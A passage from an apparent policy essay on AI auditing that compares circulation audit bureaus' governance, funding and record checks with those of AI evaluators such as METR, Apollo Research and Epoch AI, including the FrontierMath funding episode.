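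The chief executive runs the audits and interprets the rules, but has no seat on the board. A publisher who disagrees with an interpretation can appeal to the directors, nearly half of whom are publishers. The articles on penalties and appeals don't require a director to step aside when the case concerns the director's own employer or a competitor, though AAM may have a separate policy on this.

At least 18 directors must attend a meeting for its votes to count. The number of votes needed then depends on the decision:

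| Decision | Votes needed if all 35 attend | Votes needed if only 18 attend |
|---|---|---|
| Change a rule or a bylaw | 18 | 10 |
| Excuse one member from a rule | 24 | 12 |
| Put a member on probation, censure it or expel it | 18 | 18 |

At a full meeting, the 18 buyers can change a rule on their own only if they all agree, while the 17 publishers need just one buyer to join them. If two buyers are absent and every publisher attends, the publishers can pass a change alone, with 17 votes out of 33. A publisher whose revenue depends on a definition also has more reason to attend than an advertising manager for whom circulation is a small part of the job.

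Excusing a single member is harder. Even with the support of every other publisher, a publisher would have to persuade seven buyers, and some of those publishers would be competitors with no wish to help. But a committee that the board designates can also grant an exception by unanimous vote. Such a committee can even rewrite the definitions of paid circulation in the same way, although any director may ask the full board to review the matter. Because one objector can stop a committee, the chair's power to appoint its members, subject to the board's approval, may protect buyers better than their one-seat majority does.

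A penalty needs 18 votes, no matter how many directors attend. If only 18 attend, one director could block the censure of a publisher, while ten could relax the rule that the publisher had broken. Ten could also amend the bylaws that give buyers their majority, unless Illinois law requires more votes.

AAM's members can also check the board by repealing a rule with a majority vote at a members' meeting, where a tenth of the total votes is enough for a quorum. Each member has one vote, but publishers must hold a separate membership for each publication, so a newspaper chain may be able to outvote an advertiser that spends far more than the chain earns.

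### When buyers are content with high figures

The arithmetic assumes that buyers want strict rules. An advertiser certainly loses if one publisher exaggerates and the others do not, but it may lose nothing if the bureau loosens a definition for everyone.

The earlier magazine charges $20 per thousand copies and distributes 400,000, so a page costs $8,000. If a looser definition raises every magazine's reported circulation by 25% and competition lowers the rate to $16, the magazine reports 500,000 copies and a page still costs $8,000. The advertising manager can then tell the company's directors that the campaign reached a quarter more people for the same money, and has little reason to insist on the old definition.

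Agencies have even less reason to object, because they spend their clients' money and are judged partly on how large an audience they can buy with it. The bylaws don't specify how the 18 seats are divided between advertisers and agencies. Agency executives held two of the three buyers' seats that came up for election in 2025.

Advertisers and agencies sat on the board that lowered the minimum price at which a newspaper counted as paid, eventually to one cent. Their presence did not prevent the change, though they may have concluded that price was becoming a poor guide to whether anyone read a newspaper.

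Rivalry among sellers also offers some protection. Newspapers have six votes, so to change their own rules at a full meeting they need at least twelve more from other directors. Magazines compete with newspapers for advertising, so they have a reason to vote against them. That protection weakens if magazines want newspapers to support a similar change the next year. AAM merged with another auditor, BPA Worldwide, in 2023, according to the Alliance for Audited Media's *About AAM*, so publishers who dislike AAM's rules now have fewer alternatives.

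### The British and Norwegian bureaus

ABC UK's *Our History* credits ISBA, the advertisers' trade association, with founding the British bureau in 1931. The media industry now owns the bureau, and its board includes advertisers, agencies, media owners and trade bodies. Separate groups of buyers and sellers set the reporting standards for national newspapers, consumer magazines and other sectors, generally by consensus.

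Consensus lets either side block a change it dislikes. Publishers can't outvote buyers, but they can hold up any attempt to make a rule stricter. That may be part of the reason ABC UK kept bulk sales after the Wall Street Journal Europe affair. In 2020 its board also let national newspapers stop publishing their circulation. Still, the industry accepted the arrangement very widely. By 1971 more than 2,000 publications reported ABC figures, and ABC UK estimates that they accounted for 90% of press advertising. This is weak evidence that the standards were demanding, because an industry-owned bureau ought to be good at winning the industry's acceptance.

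Norway's national media authority, Medietilsynet, was a part-owner of Norsk Opplagskontroll, a company that checked newspapers' circulation. According to its annual report for 2020, Medietilsynet had held a third of the company's shares and votes since May 2001. The other owners were two publishers' associations. Medietilsynet pays out press subsidies that depend partly on circulation, so an inflated figure could cost it money, just as it could an advertiser.

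Its influence was limited because the two associations could outvote it and also controlled most of what happened outside the company. *Opplagsregler 2018 m/veiledning* (Huus and Schøyen, 2018) describes a system in which the associations adopted the counting rules, paid for the checks and decided the penalties, while Norsk Opplagskontroll approved or rejected the figures. Advertisers and agencies were told of corrections large enough to matter in the market, but had no formal part in making the rules.

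As one would expect, publishers in that position wrote themselves a definition that was generous in some respects. From 2018 a subscription counted in full whatever the reader paid, even if the first month cost one krone. Newspapers also used a formula to add an allowance for free copies. But the associations limited total discounts to 15% of the full-price value of a paper's subscriptions, and a paper that exceeded the limit had to subtract the equivalent number of subscriptions from its count. Huus and Schøyen give the example of a paper with 5,600 subscribers, whose subscriptions would be worth 9 million kroner at full price. Its limit is 1.35 million kroner, but it has given 2 million in discounts. The excess of 650,000 kroner is equivalent to 404 subscriptions at the average full price of about 1,607 kroner, so the paper must report 5,196.

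AAM's definition of a paid newspaper has no comparable ceiling, even though buyers hold the majority on its board, so the rule that sellers wrote for themselves is stricter on this point.

Medietilsynet reported in March 2021 that it was giving up its share in the company, which would close that spring. By June, under Mediebedriftene's *Opplagsregler 2021 m/veiledning* (2021), an officer of the larger publishers' association was approving the circulation figures. A newspaper that disputes the officer's decision now appeals to the association's own administration, and then to its market committee. The rules still include the discount ceiling and the requirement to inspect every paper on site once in six years, so the state's departure evidently did not lead publishers to loosen the written rules at once. It is harder to know whether an employee of their association is as willing as a separate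 company to reject a large member's figure, and the rulebook is no evidence either way.

Three bureaus are too few to show which structure produces the most accurate figures, especially since they count different things. They do give reason to doubt that a majority of seats for buyers is enough, or always necessary.

### Who could take the buyers' seats in AI

No group in AI corresponds exactly to the advertiser. The table lists the groups that Brundage and colleagues expect to rely on audits, but separates business customers from the wider public. Its judgments are rough.

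| Possible directors | Stake in accuracy | Technical knowledge | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Strong on reliability, weak on harm to outsiders | High at large banks and software firms, low at most others | Fair, unless they resell the models |
| Insurers | Strong, up to the limit of the policy | Strong on pricing losses, newer to AI | Good, unless developers are major clients |
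| Investors | Strong before they invest, mixed afterwards | Varies widely | Poor among a developer's shareholders |
| Governments | Broad, including harm to people who bought nothing | Concentrated in a few institutes | Good in law, weaker where access is voluntary |
| The public | Strongest, because it bears the harm | Low on average, though it can appoint experts | Good |

Insurers are the closest equivalent to advertisers, because an insurer that covers the damage done by a model pays if the developer has overstated the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, and that a draft standard for doing so already exists. An insurer has no reason to want a flattering finding, and might prefer one that is too negative because it could then charge more.

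But an insurer has little reason to care about losses it won't have to pay for. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $200 million of damage or $200 billion. It can also refuse to cover the worst cases, as some insurers already do. A board run by insurers would probably handle frequent, moderate harms well but be much less interested in the rare catastrophes that worry governments.

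Investors are less suited to govern the auditor than they first appear. Before investing in a developer, they want an accurate audit. Once they own shares, they still want to know the truth but may not want others to know it, because bad news lowers the value of those shares.

Governments have the broadest reason to care about harm from AI, and public money pays for some of it. But they also buy AI for their armed forces and want their own country's companies to succeed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough, to do the audits themselves. They also argue that private auditing prevents any single institution from having too much power over AI. These objections to a government monopoly on auditing carry less weight against giving governments a few seats on an auditor's board.

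It is difficult to choose who should represent the public. AAM's advertisers elect their directors from a list of members, but there is no such list of the people an AI system might injure. A legislature, consumer organizations or hospitals could each appoint someone. AAM's practice of not paying directors would have to end. It works because an agency keeps paying its executive during board meetings, but a nurse or a retired engineer would be giving up the time unpaid, and would face full-time specialists on the board.

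No group meets all three criteria. Insurers and government appointees together come closest, with public members added to raise the harms that neither would pay for. Business customers should have some seats because they know how the systems behave in use, but giving them a majority would recreate AAM's problem, since a customer that has already bought a product may be happy for it to be certified too easily.

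### Who governs the existing AI bodies

The organizations that now influence AI evaluation fall well short of a balanced board.

Leading developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on how to assess their models. In its report on outside assessment, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developers to judge when and how deeply their models are assessed. Outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. The Forum says that it is describing what its members do or are considering, and that no prescribed standards exist yet. The guidance is useful work for a trade association, but if regulators adopted it as a standard, they would be relying on rules written by the sellers, as Norway's advertisers did, without Norway's separate tradition of inspecting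 every seller.

METR and AVERI are non-profits, not trade associations, so developers do not elect their boards. This protects their conclusions from a vote by the companies they study, but it also means that developers have not committed to any terms. AAM's members agree, as a condition of membership, to let it see all the books and records it considers necessary at any time, while an independent evaluator has to ask for access. Some evaluators also depend on developers for funding, as Brundage and colleagues note, and a board with no developers on it can still hesitate to publish something that might lose the organization its next test. Insurers, customers and the public do not elect these boards either, so outsiders who distrust an evaluator cannot vote out its directors.

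UK AISI and CAISI answer to their governments. A government can give its institute money, classified information and a legal mandate, none of which a non-profit can create for itself, but it can also change the institute's purpose. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes, dropping the word "safety". Medietilsynet's exit is a small example of the same risk, since a state that joins an auditing arrangement can change its priorities a few years later.

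### Whether developers should have a vote

The best argument for giving developers seats on the auditor's board is that publishers agreed to regular inspection once they had a share in running ABC. AI developers might similarly accept deeper inspection by a body whose rules they helped write.

AI developers also know things that a standards board needs to know. The Frontier Model Forum explains that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring instructions. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change the result. A board without that knowledge could easily write a rule that no laboratory can follow, or one that any laboratory can satisfy without doing anything useful. Sellers also sometimes want strict rules. Brundage and colleagues recount that aviation executives supported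 the 1926 American law that introduced federal safety standards because they thought their business could not reach its potential without such standards.

Developers who govern the auditor would be setting the tests they have to pass. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Established developers could also favor requirements they already meet but a smaller competitor could not afford.

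An AI auditor would be more vulnerable to pressure from the companies it audits than the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC) was. ABC had enough members to survive a quarrel with almost any publisher, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If one of them threatened to leave, the auditor could lose a large part of the field it covers, so a developer might have far more influence than its one vote gives it.

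The case for listening to developers is much stronger than the case for letting them decide. They could sit on technical committees and hold a minority of seats on the board that sets standards, but have no vote on penalties, appeals or excusing a particular company from a rule. Changing a rule would require both a majority of the whole board and a majority of the directors who do not represent developers. At a full meeting of AAM's board, publishers now need the support of only one buyer to change a rule. Under an equivalent requirement, they would need ten.

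The arrangement would need protection, because a board that can rewrite its constitution with ten votes can abolish any safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose that government give final approval to the standards of the body that oversees auditors. The same approval could cover changes to the board's composition. A government that wanted weaker standards could still agree to a bad change, but it would have to do so publicly, and developers could not make the change alone.

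## Paying for audits and handling conflicts of interest

An auditor can have a well-balanced board and still get much of its money from the companies it inspects. Circulation auditors accept this funding and try to limit what a publisher gets for paying. AI evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the developers they evaluate. One of the best known refuses it, and another asks developers to pay the market rate.

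### What a publisher's money buys

Every class of member of the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) pays annual fees, and advertisers, agencies and publishers get access to its circulation database in return. Under AAM's rules, each publisher also pays the full cost of its own audit. The board sets both the annual fees and the audit rates. A new applicant deposits the estimated cost of its first audit, and loses the deposit if it refuses to keep records that an auditor can use.

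AAM will not release a report on a publication that owes it money. By itself, this rule would let a publisher suppress a bad report by not paying, but the board can censure or expel members for non-payment. AAM keeps its fee schedule at its offices rather than in its rulebook, so the rules don't show how heavily it relies on publishers.

Paying for an audit gives a publisher little influence over it. AAM employs the auditors and chooses which ones to send. A publisher who objects to an auditor has to explain why, and AAM decides whether the reasons are good enough. The auditor earns the same salary whether or not the publisher is pleased, whereas a firm the publisher hired directly would have to worry about losing next year's contract.

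AAM as a whole is more exposed to pressure from publishers than any one of its auditors is. A newspaper chain pays a set of fees for each title, and AAM would lose all of those fees if the chain left. Publishers also have an interest in cheap audits, and they hold nearly half the votes on the board that sets the audit rate. If the rate is too low, auditors have less time to find problems.

A publisher could also reward a lenient auditor with a job. If, within 12 months of an audit's release, the publisher hires someone who worked on or reviewed it, AAM audits the same period again or reviews the first audit, at the publisher's expense. The rule doesn't stop auditors from changing jobs, which would be hard to do in a small trade. But a publisher that had traded a job for a lenient audit would have to pay for someone else to look for what the first auditor overlooked. The rule doesn't penalize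 the auditor, and it doesn't cover jobs that start after the 12 months or people who move from a publisher to AAM.

Members also give up the right to claim money from AAM for a careless audit, unless a court finds intentional misconduct. An advertiser who overpaid because an auditor missed something can still sue the publisher. The waiver protects a non-profit that one large judgment might ruin, but it also removes a financial reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower protection for AI auditors, covering only those who followed established good practice. That seems better, provided there is a written standard for good practice.

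### When one publisher challenges another

Any AAM member can ask for a special investigation of a publication's circulation. A committee of three, led by a director, decides whether to hold one. A rival publication that requests an investigation pays a deposit, and the final bill depends on how much the auditors reduce each side's circulation figure.

Suppose that it costs $20,000 to examine each of the two publications, or $40,000 altogether. AAM's rules would divide the bill like this:

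| Target's figure cut by | Requester's figure cut by | Requester pays | Target pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any amount | $40,000 | Nothing |
| 4% | Any amount | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 6% | 1% | Nothing | $40,000 |
| 6% | 3% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 6% | 6% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The thresholds are 2% and 5%. Suppose a publisher with accurate figures thinks its rival's figures are equally likely to be 6% or 1% too high. It can expect to pay half of the $40,000 bill, or $20,000. If it is 80% sure that they are 6% too high, the expected cost falls to $8,000. A publisher that has exaggerated its own circulation has much less reason to complain, because it will have to pay part of the bill and will expose its own exaggeration.

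This discourages publishers from using investigations to harass each other, but it also protects moderate exaggeration. In the second row, the requester was right about its rival's 4% error and still pays three-quarters of the bill. Yet elsewhere in its rules, AAM treats any discrepancy above 3% as serious enough that the publisher must repeat the explanation in its next two reports.

The cost rules cover only publications, so an advertiser can apparently request an investigation without paying. This is sensible because an advertiser has no circulation figure of its own at risk and gains only a little from correcting one publisher's figure.

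A publisher can also ask to have its own figures or a competitor's audited a second time by a different auditor, but it must provide evidence and another deposit. If the new average is within 3% of the old one, the publisher that asked pays for the second audit. This makes it expensive to keep requesting audits until one gives a favorable result.

AI developers could use a similar rule for numerical claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. Competitors have the expertise to notice an implausible figure and a motive to report it. But the cost of an investigation would hardly deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year and might deter a small competitor or a university, so the deposit would have to depend on the requester's size. There is also no obvious equivalent of 5% for a claim that safeguards are adequate.

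### Rival bureaus

AAM's control over who audits a publisher matters less if the publisher can go to another bureau. American publishers had several to choose from. BPA Worldwide mainly audited trade magazines, while Verified Audit Circulation and the Circulation Verification Council audited many community papers, including free ones.

We lack good evidence that publishers shopped for the most lenient bureau. Nobody seems to have published a convincing test, such as a comparison of the same publications' figures under two bureaus, or data showing that publishers tended to switch bureaus just after a bad audit.

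Some papers also had innocent reasons to use another auditor. For example, a weekly that gave away 40% of its copies could not join ABC until the bureau relaxed its membership rule in 2010. ABC may have relaxed the rule to compete for members, or because it had noticed how many respectable papers it was turning away.

Competition can do harm even if no publisher switches, because a bureau's board may reject a strict rule for fear that members will leave. This wouldn't appear in any record of departures. AAM does bar members from invoking its rules or procedures, without its written permission, in connection with a report it did not prepare, so a publisher can't hire a cheaper auditor and advertise the result as "audited to AAM standards".

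An AI developer has more freedom than a publisher did, because it can often choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a favorable auditor. Under standard terms, a developer couldn't ask one evaluator after another for, say, a veto over publication until one agreed, but it could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

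### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence about paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 a court had required heavily polluting plants there to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator. The scheme had some safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its staff had to renew their certification, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

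Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The plants that disclosed a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Evidently, many auditors were skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate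 quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks at those plants found 59% of readings above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

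The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported compliance less often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But the improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

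The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

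Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional back-checks. The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. The larger fee probably didn't make auditors more honest directly, since it paid them only 21,000 rupees more, while taking the measurements properly cost them about 26,000 more.

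The reformed plants lost their choice of auditor and stopped paying the auditor at the same time. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing the choice is enough on its own, which is the most important question for AAM because it removes the choice but keeps the payment. The experiment also didn't test a levy on the plants, because the researchers had raised the central fund themselves.

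The back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but an AI test is much harder to repeat exactly. A second team could still repeat a random sample of an evaluator's scored tests, which would at least expose an evaluator that had never run them.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

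METR also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR's founder, Barnes, said earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter policy makes sense because these employees often own shares in their employer and stand to lose money if an evaluation goes badly.

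METR does accept a lot of free use of developers' models, both for evaluations and for its other research, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. If a developer withdrew the free access, METR could pay to use the developer's public models, though that would use up donations. It could not buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agreed. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore still lose a lot by annoying one.

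By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a properly paid profession (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It won't accept payment that depends on the result, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

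These are sensible rules, and a contract fee is easier to disclose and value than an open-ended gift of computing. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a stake in the result, because a developer who gets a harsh report can give the next contract to somebody else, as the factories in Gujarat could.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and runs its own tests of models, is funded by donations and paid work. Its *Our Funding* lists commissions and collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, among others. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the work will be public, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients.

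The same list shows how narrow philanthropic funding can be. Of about $50 million in large donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI gives an amount, nearly $48 million, or 96%, came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Losing that donor would hurt Epoch more than losing any one of its AI company clients. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that it will then have more money if AI becomes more important. An organization that publishes measurements of AI progress has a reason to avoid deliberately holding shares whose prices those measurements might move. A broad fund would serve much the same purpose without raising questions.

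People who move between evaluators and developers create a further conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. These would also cover someone who leaves a developer to audit it, which AAM's hiring rule does not. Such periods would be burdensome in a field with few experts. Barnes observed that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies already hurt METR's recruiting, and a ban on joining a developer afterwards would make METR's jobs harder to fill. AAM's method of checking the work again would not burden the employee. In AI, it would work only if the evaluator had kept full records and the developer had kept the version of the model that the evaluator tested.

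### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch uses to compare AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it.

The following month, OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of the problems, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. Epoch had just received OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did so, but still didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

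Those details came out after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

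Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know any of this. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so systematically.

OpenAI's access to the solutions raised a more serious doubt than its funding did. A company that has the answers can train its model on them, or its staff could use the problems to decide which version of a model to release. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before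 setting record with o3*.

Epoch later tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But it illustrates why a sponsor's announcement is a poor substitute for the evaluator's own test.

The 50 withheld solutions were the best safeguard in the arrangement because they didn't depend on trusting OpenAI's promise, but they can detect only a large discrepancy. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right, depending on chance. If a model scored 25% on the other problems because it had seen the answers, but could really solve only 10%, it would probably get about 5 of the 50 right, and Epoch would have good reason to be suspicious. If it could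 really solve 20%, Epoch probably couldn't detect the difference.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists its clients. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, when OpenAI commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, Epoch kept 20 of them in a private holdout set, a much larger share than before. Epoch still works with OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among their 2026 projects. Google DeepMind also worked with Epoch that year to evaluate one of its systems on FrontierMath, a test that a competitor partly owned.

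In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions out of 350 problems. There is no sign that OpenAI's money caused the errors, but the secrecy probably made them harder to find, since few outside mathematicians could look at the problems. A test whose answers must not leak needs some secrecy, but the sponsor shouldn't decide which outsiders may check it.

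### Choosing a source of money

If each developer pays its own auditor, the cost falls on the company that creates the risk, and funding for audits will grow with the industry. But Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives, and the experience with factory audits in Gujarat is a good reason to agree. The old system there already had rotation, certification and penalties for false reports, but these rules did little while the factory chose the auditor and controlled the fee. Disclosure and cooling-off periods for AI auditors could be just as weak if developers can still hire whomever they like.

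A pooled levy would remove much of the conflict of interest. Developers would pay into a fund, and an organization they didn't control would choose the auditors and pay them a set fee. The main difficulty is the small number of developers. Suppose an auditing body needs $60 million a year and five developers contribute equally. If one leaves, the body loses $12 million. If contributions depend on revenue, which seems fairer, the largest company might pay half and could threaten to withdraw $30 million. A voluntary levy would therefore need a large reserve and multi-year contracts, and a compulsory one would need a law. The levy would also have to be high enough to pay for real tests, since the low price of an audit in Gujarat was a sign that auditors weren't doing the work.

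Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent evaluation so far, and it lets an evaluator study questions that no customer would pay for. But donors can change their minds, and they often have strong views about AI. A donation also doesn't give an evaluator the right to inspect a developer's records.

Insurers, investors and business customers could pay for audits instead. Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays affects the results. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. But once a finding is public, everyone can use it, so each insurer would prefer to let another pay for it. If buyers keep the findings private to prevent this, people who might be harmed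 by a model won't see them.

A government can pay for work that benefits people who aren't customers, and can use taxes to decide who contributes. But its funding depends on annual budgets and political priorities, and a government hoping for investment from an AI company may not want to fund a report that embarrasses that company. It would be safer for the government to make a levy compulsory and let a separate body choose the auditors than to pay each auditor itself.

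Several developers could start without a law by agreeing to pay a fixed price into a common account, accept an auditor drawn at random from an approved list, and let a second team repeat some of the work. They could object to an auditor for stated reasons, as AAM's publishers can, but a committee without developers on it would rule on the objection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of audits. Such funding could pay for the second team. Philanthropic money would be especially useful because the second team should not depend on the same fund as the auditor.

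## Obtaining records and testing a claim

Independent funding leaves an auditor free to report what it finds, but the auditor still needs a way to check the publisher's claims. Circulation auditors compare a publisher's figure with records that exist for other reasons, such as invoices for paper and payments from newsagents. A publisher can easily inflate one number in a statement, but to support the false figure it would also need matching records from suppliers, distributors and readers, most of whom have no reason to help.

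AI evaluators have relied mainly on running their own tests, and have seen much less of the developers' records.

### From the press to the reader

A newspaper audit starts with the publisher's statement. Under the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM)'s rules, newspapers normally file circulation figures every six months, and an executive certifies that they are true "to the best of our knowledge". This commits the publisher to a claim before the auditor arrives, though it doesn't guarantee that the figures are true, just as the oath under the 1912 law didn't. AAM also requires publishers to use one accounting method for the whole period, so they can't change how they estimate unsold copies in a bad month.

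Morton (2004), a newspaper analyst whose firm belonged to ABC, wrote in *Hyping the Numbers* that an ABC auditor then visited the newspaper and examined pressroom reports, newsprint invoices and records of the paper in stock. Suppose a newspaper claims to have printed 100,000 copies a day on 300 days, and each copy weighs 200 grams. Those 30 million copies would have needed 6,000 tonnes of paper. If the newspaper started with 400 tonnes, bought 5,300 and ended with 500, it used 5,200 tonnes. Even if the presses wasted nothing, that is enough for only 26 million copies, or about 86,700 a day.

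This check exposes claimed copies that were never printed. A publisher that prints 100,000 copies and throws 20,000 away will still pass, but it has to pay for the extra paper.

The auditor then subtracts copies that nobody bought. A newsagent who takes 100 copies and sells 70 normally gets credit for the other 30. If the publisher records only ten returns, the auditor can catch the discrepancy by checking the credit on the newsagent's account. To hide it, the publisher might give credit for ten copies and pay the newsagent for the other 20 as a "bonus". AAM therefore requires publishers that pay bonuses or limit returns to document that they aren't reimbursing anyone for unsold copies. Morton thought that deliberate mishandling of returns was central to the frauds that came to light in 2004.

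Auditors can also check prices and payments. Publishers must keep copies of their subscription offers and of their contracts with the agents who sell subscriptions. Auditors can use these records to find copies that sold below the minimum price, came free with something else, or went to customers who never paid. According to Morton, a new publisher at the Chicago Sun-Times discovered the fraud there by noticing that revenue didn't match the number of copies sold.

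The one-cent rule weakened this check. If a newspaper costs $1 and a paid copy must bring in at least half of that, a publisher that invents 10,000 sales has to explain $5,000 in missing revenue. Under the one-cent rule, it would have to explain only $100.

AAM has a formula for counting paid copies from coin-operated racks, where a reader can pay for one newspaper and take three. In its example, a publisher puts out 1,000 copies at ten cents each and gets 200 back, so the racks should contain $80. If they contain at least 75% of that, or $60, all 800 unreturned copies count as paid. If they contain only $50, the auditor divides the $10 shortfall by 7.5 cents and deducts 133 copies, leaving 667. The formula is generous to publishers, since $50 would have bought only 500 copies at full price, but it has the advantage that everyone knows the tolerance before the auditor opens the racks.

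Many publishers use independent contractors to deliver their newspapers, and a publisher's own books may show only that a contractor took 5,000 copies. The contractor's delivery lists and receipts can show whether it had customers for them. If an auditor can't see those records, the publisher could count copies that went no further than a warehouse.

Finally, the auditor interviews a random sample of subscribers. This can expose invented names and people who cancelled long ago. According to Morton, a key aim was to establish that whoever received the newspaper had paid for it, which newsprint invoices and press counts can't show.

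The Alliance for Audited Media now conducts most audits digitally, using documents such as subscriber files, billing registers and postal records. When it needs to test something in the field, it arranges a convenient time with the publisher. This makes audits cheaper and less disruptive, but it gives a dishonest publisher time to prepare, as Newsday's staff did when they staged evidence for ABC's auditors.

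### Rules that make the publisher prove its figure

The Alliance for Audited Media has the right to see members' records at any time. It can use this right to check a single detail, look into figures it hasn't released yet, or reopen an audit it has already published. An auditor could do little of this if it had to negotiate for each document. The board can expel a member for refusing an auditor full access.

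A publisher that sells through distributors is also responsible for the accuracy and completeness of their records, and for AAM's access to them, as if they were its own. In practice, the publisher has to put these obligations in its contracts with distributors. AAM has no power over a distributor that isn't a member, but it can refuse to count the distributor's copies.

AAM's most useful rule is probably that it can deduct any circulation a publisher can't support with adequate records. If a newspaper claims 100,000 copies and has lost the paperwork for 6,000, AAM can report 94,000 without having to prove that the 6,000 were false. The newspaper may have sold those copies, so the rule will sometimes hurt an honest publisher that kept poor records. But if the auditor had to prove each copy false, a dishonest publisher's best strategy would be to keep no records.

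The publisher has some protections. The auditor must explain the specific facts behind a deduction, and the publisher can appeal to AAM's chief executive and then to the board. AAM must also keep the records confidential and use them only for its audits and reports, unless the board authorizes another use. Subscriber lists and distributors' terms would be valuable to a competitor, so few publishers would share them without a promise of confidentiality.

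If a publisher's records are too poor to audit, AAM can suspend its reports on the publication and require the publisher to sign an agreement admitting the problem and promising to keep proper records. The publisher continues to pay membership fees in the meantime. AAM also suspends its reports if slow answers from a publisher or its distributor prevent the auditor from presenting final findings within six months of the audit period, so a publisher can't escape a bad result by delaying indefinitely.

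### What a sample can detect

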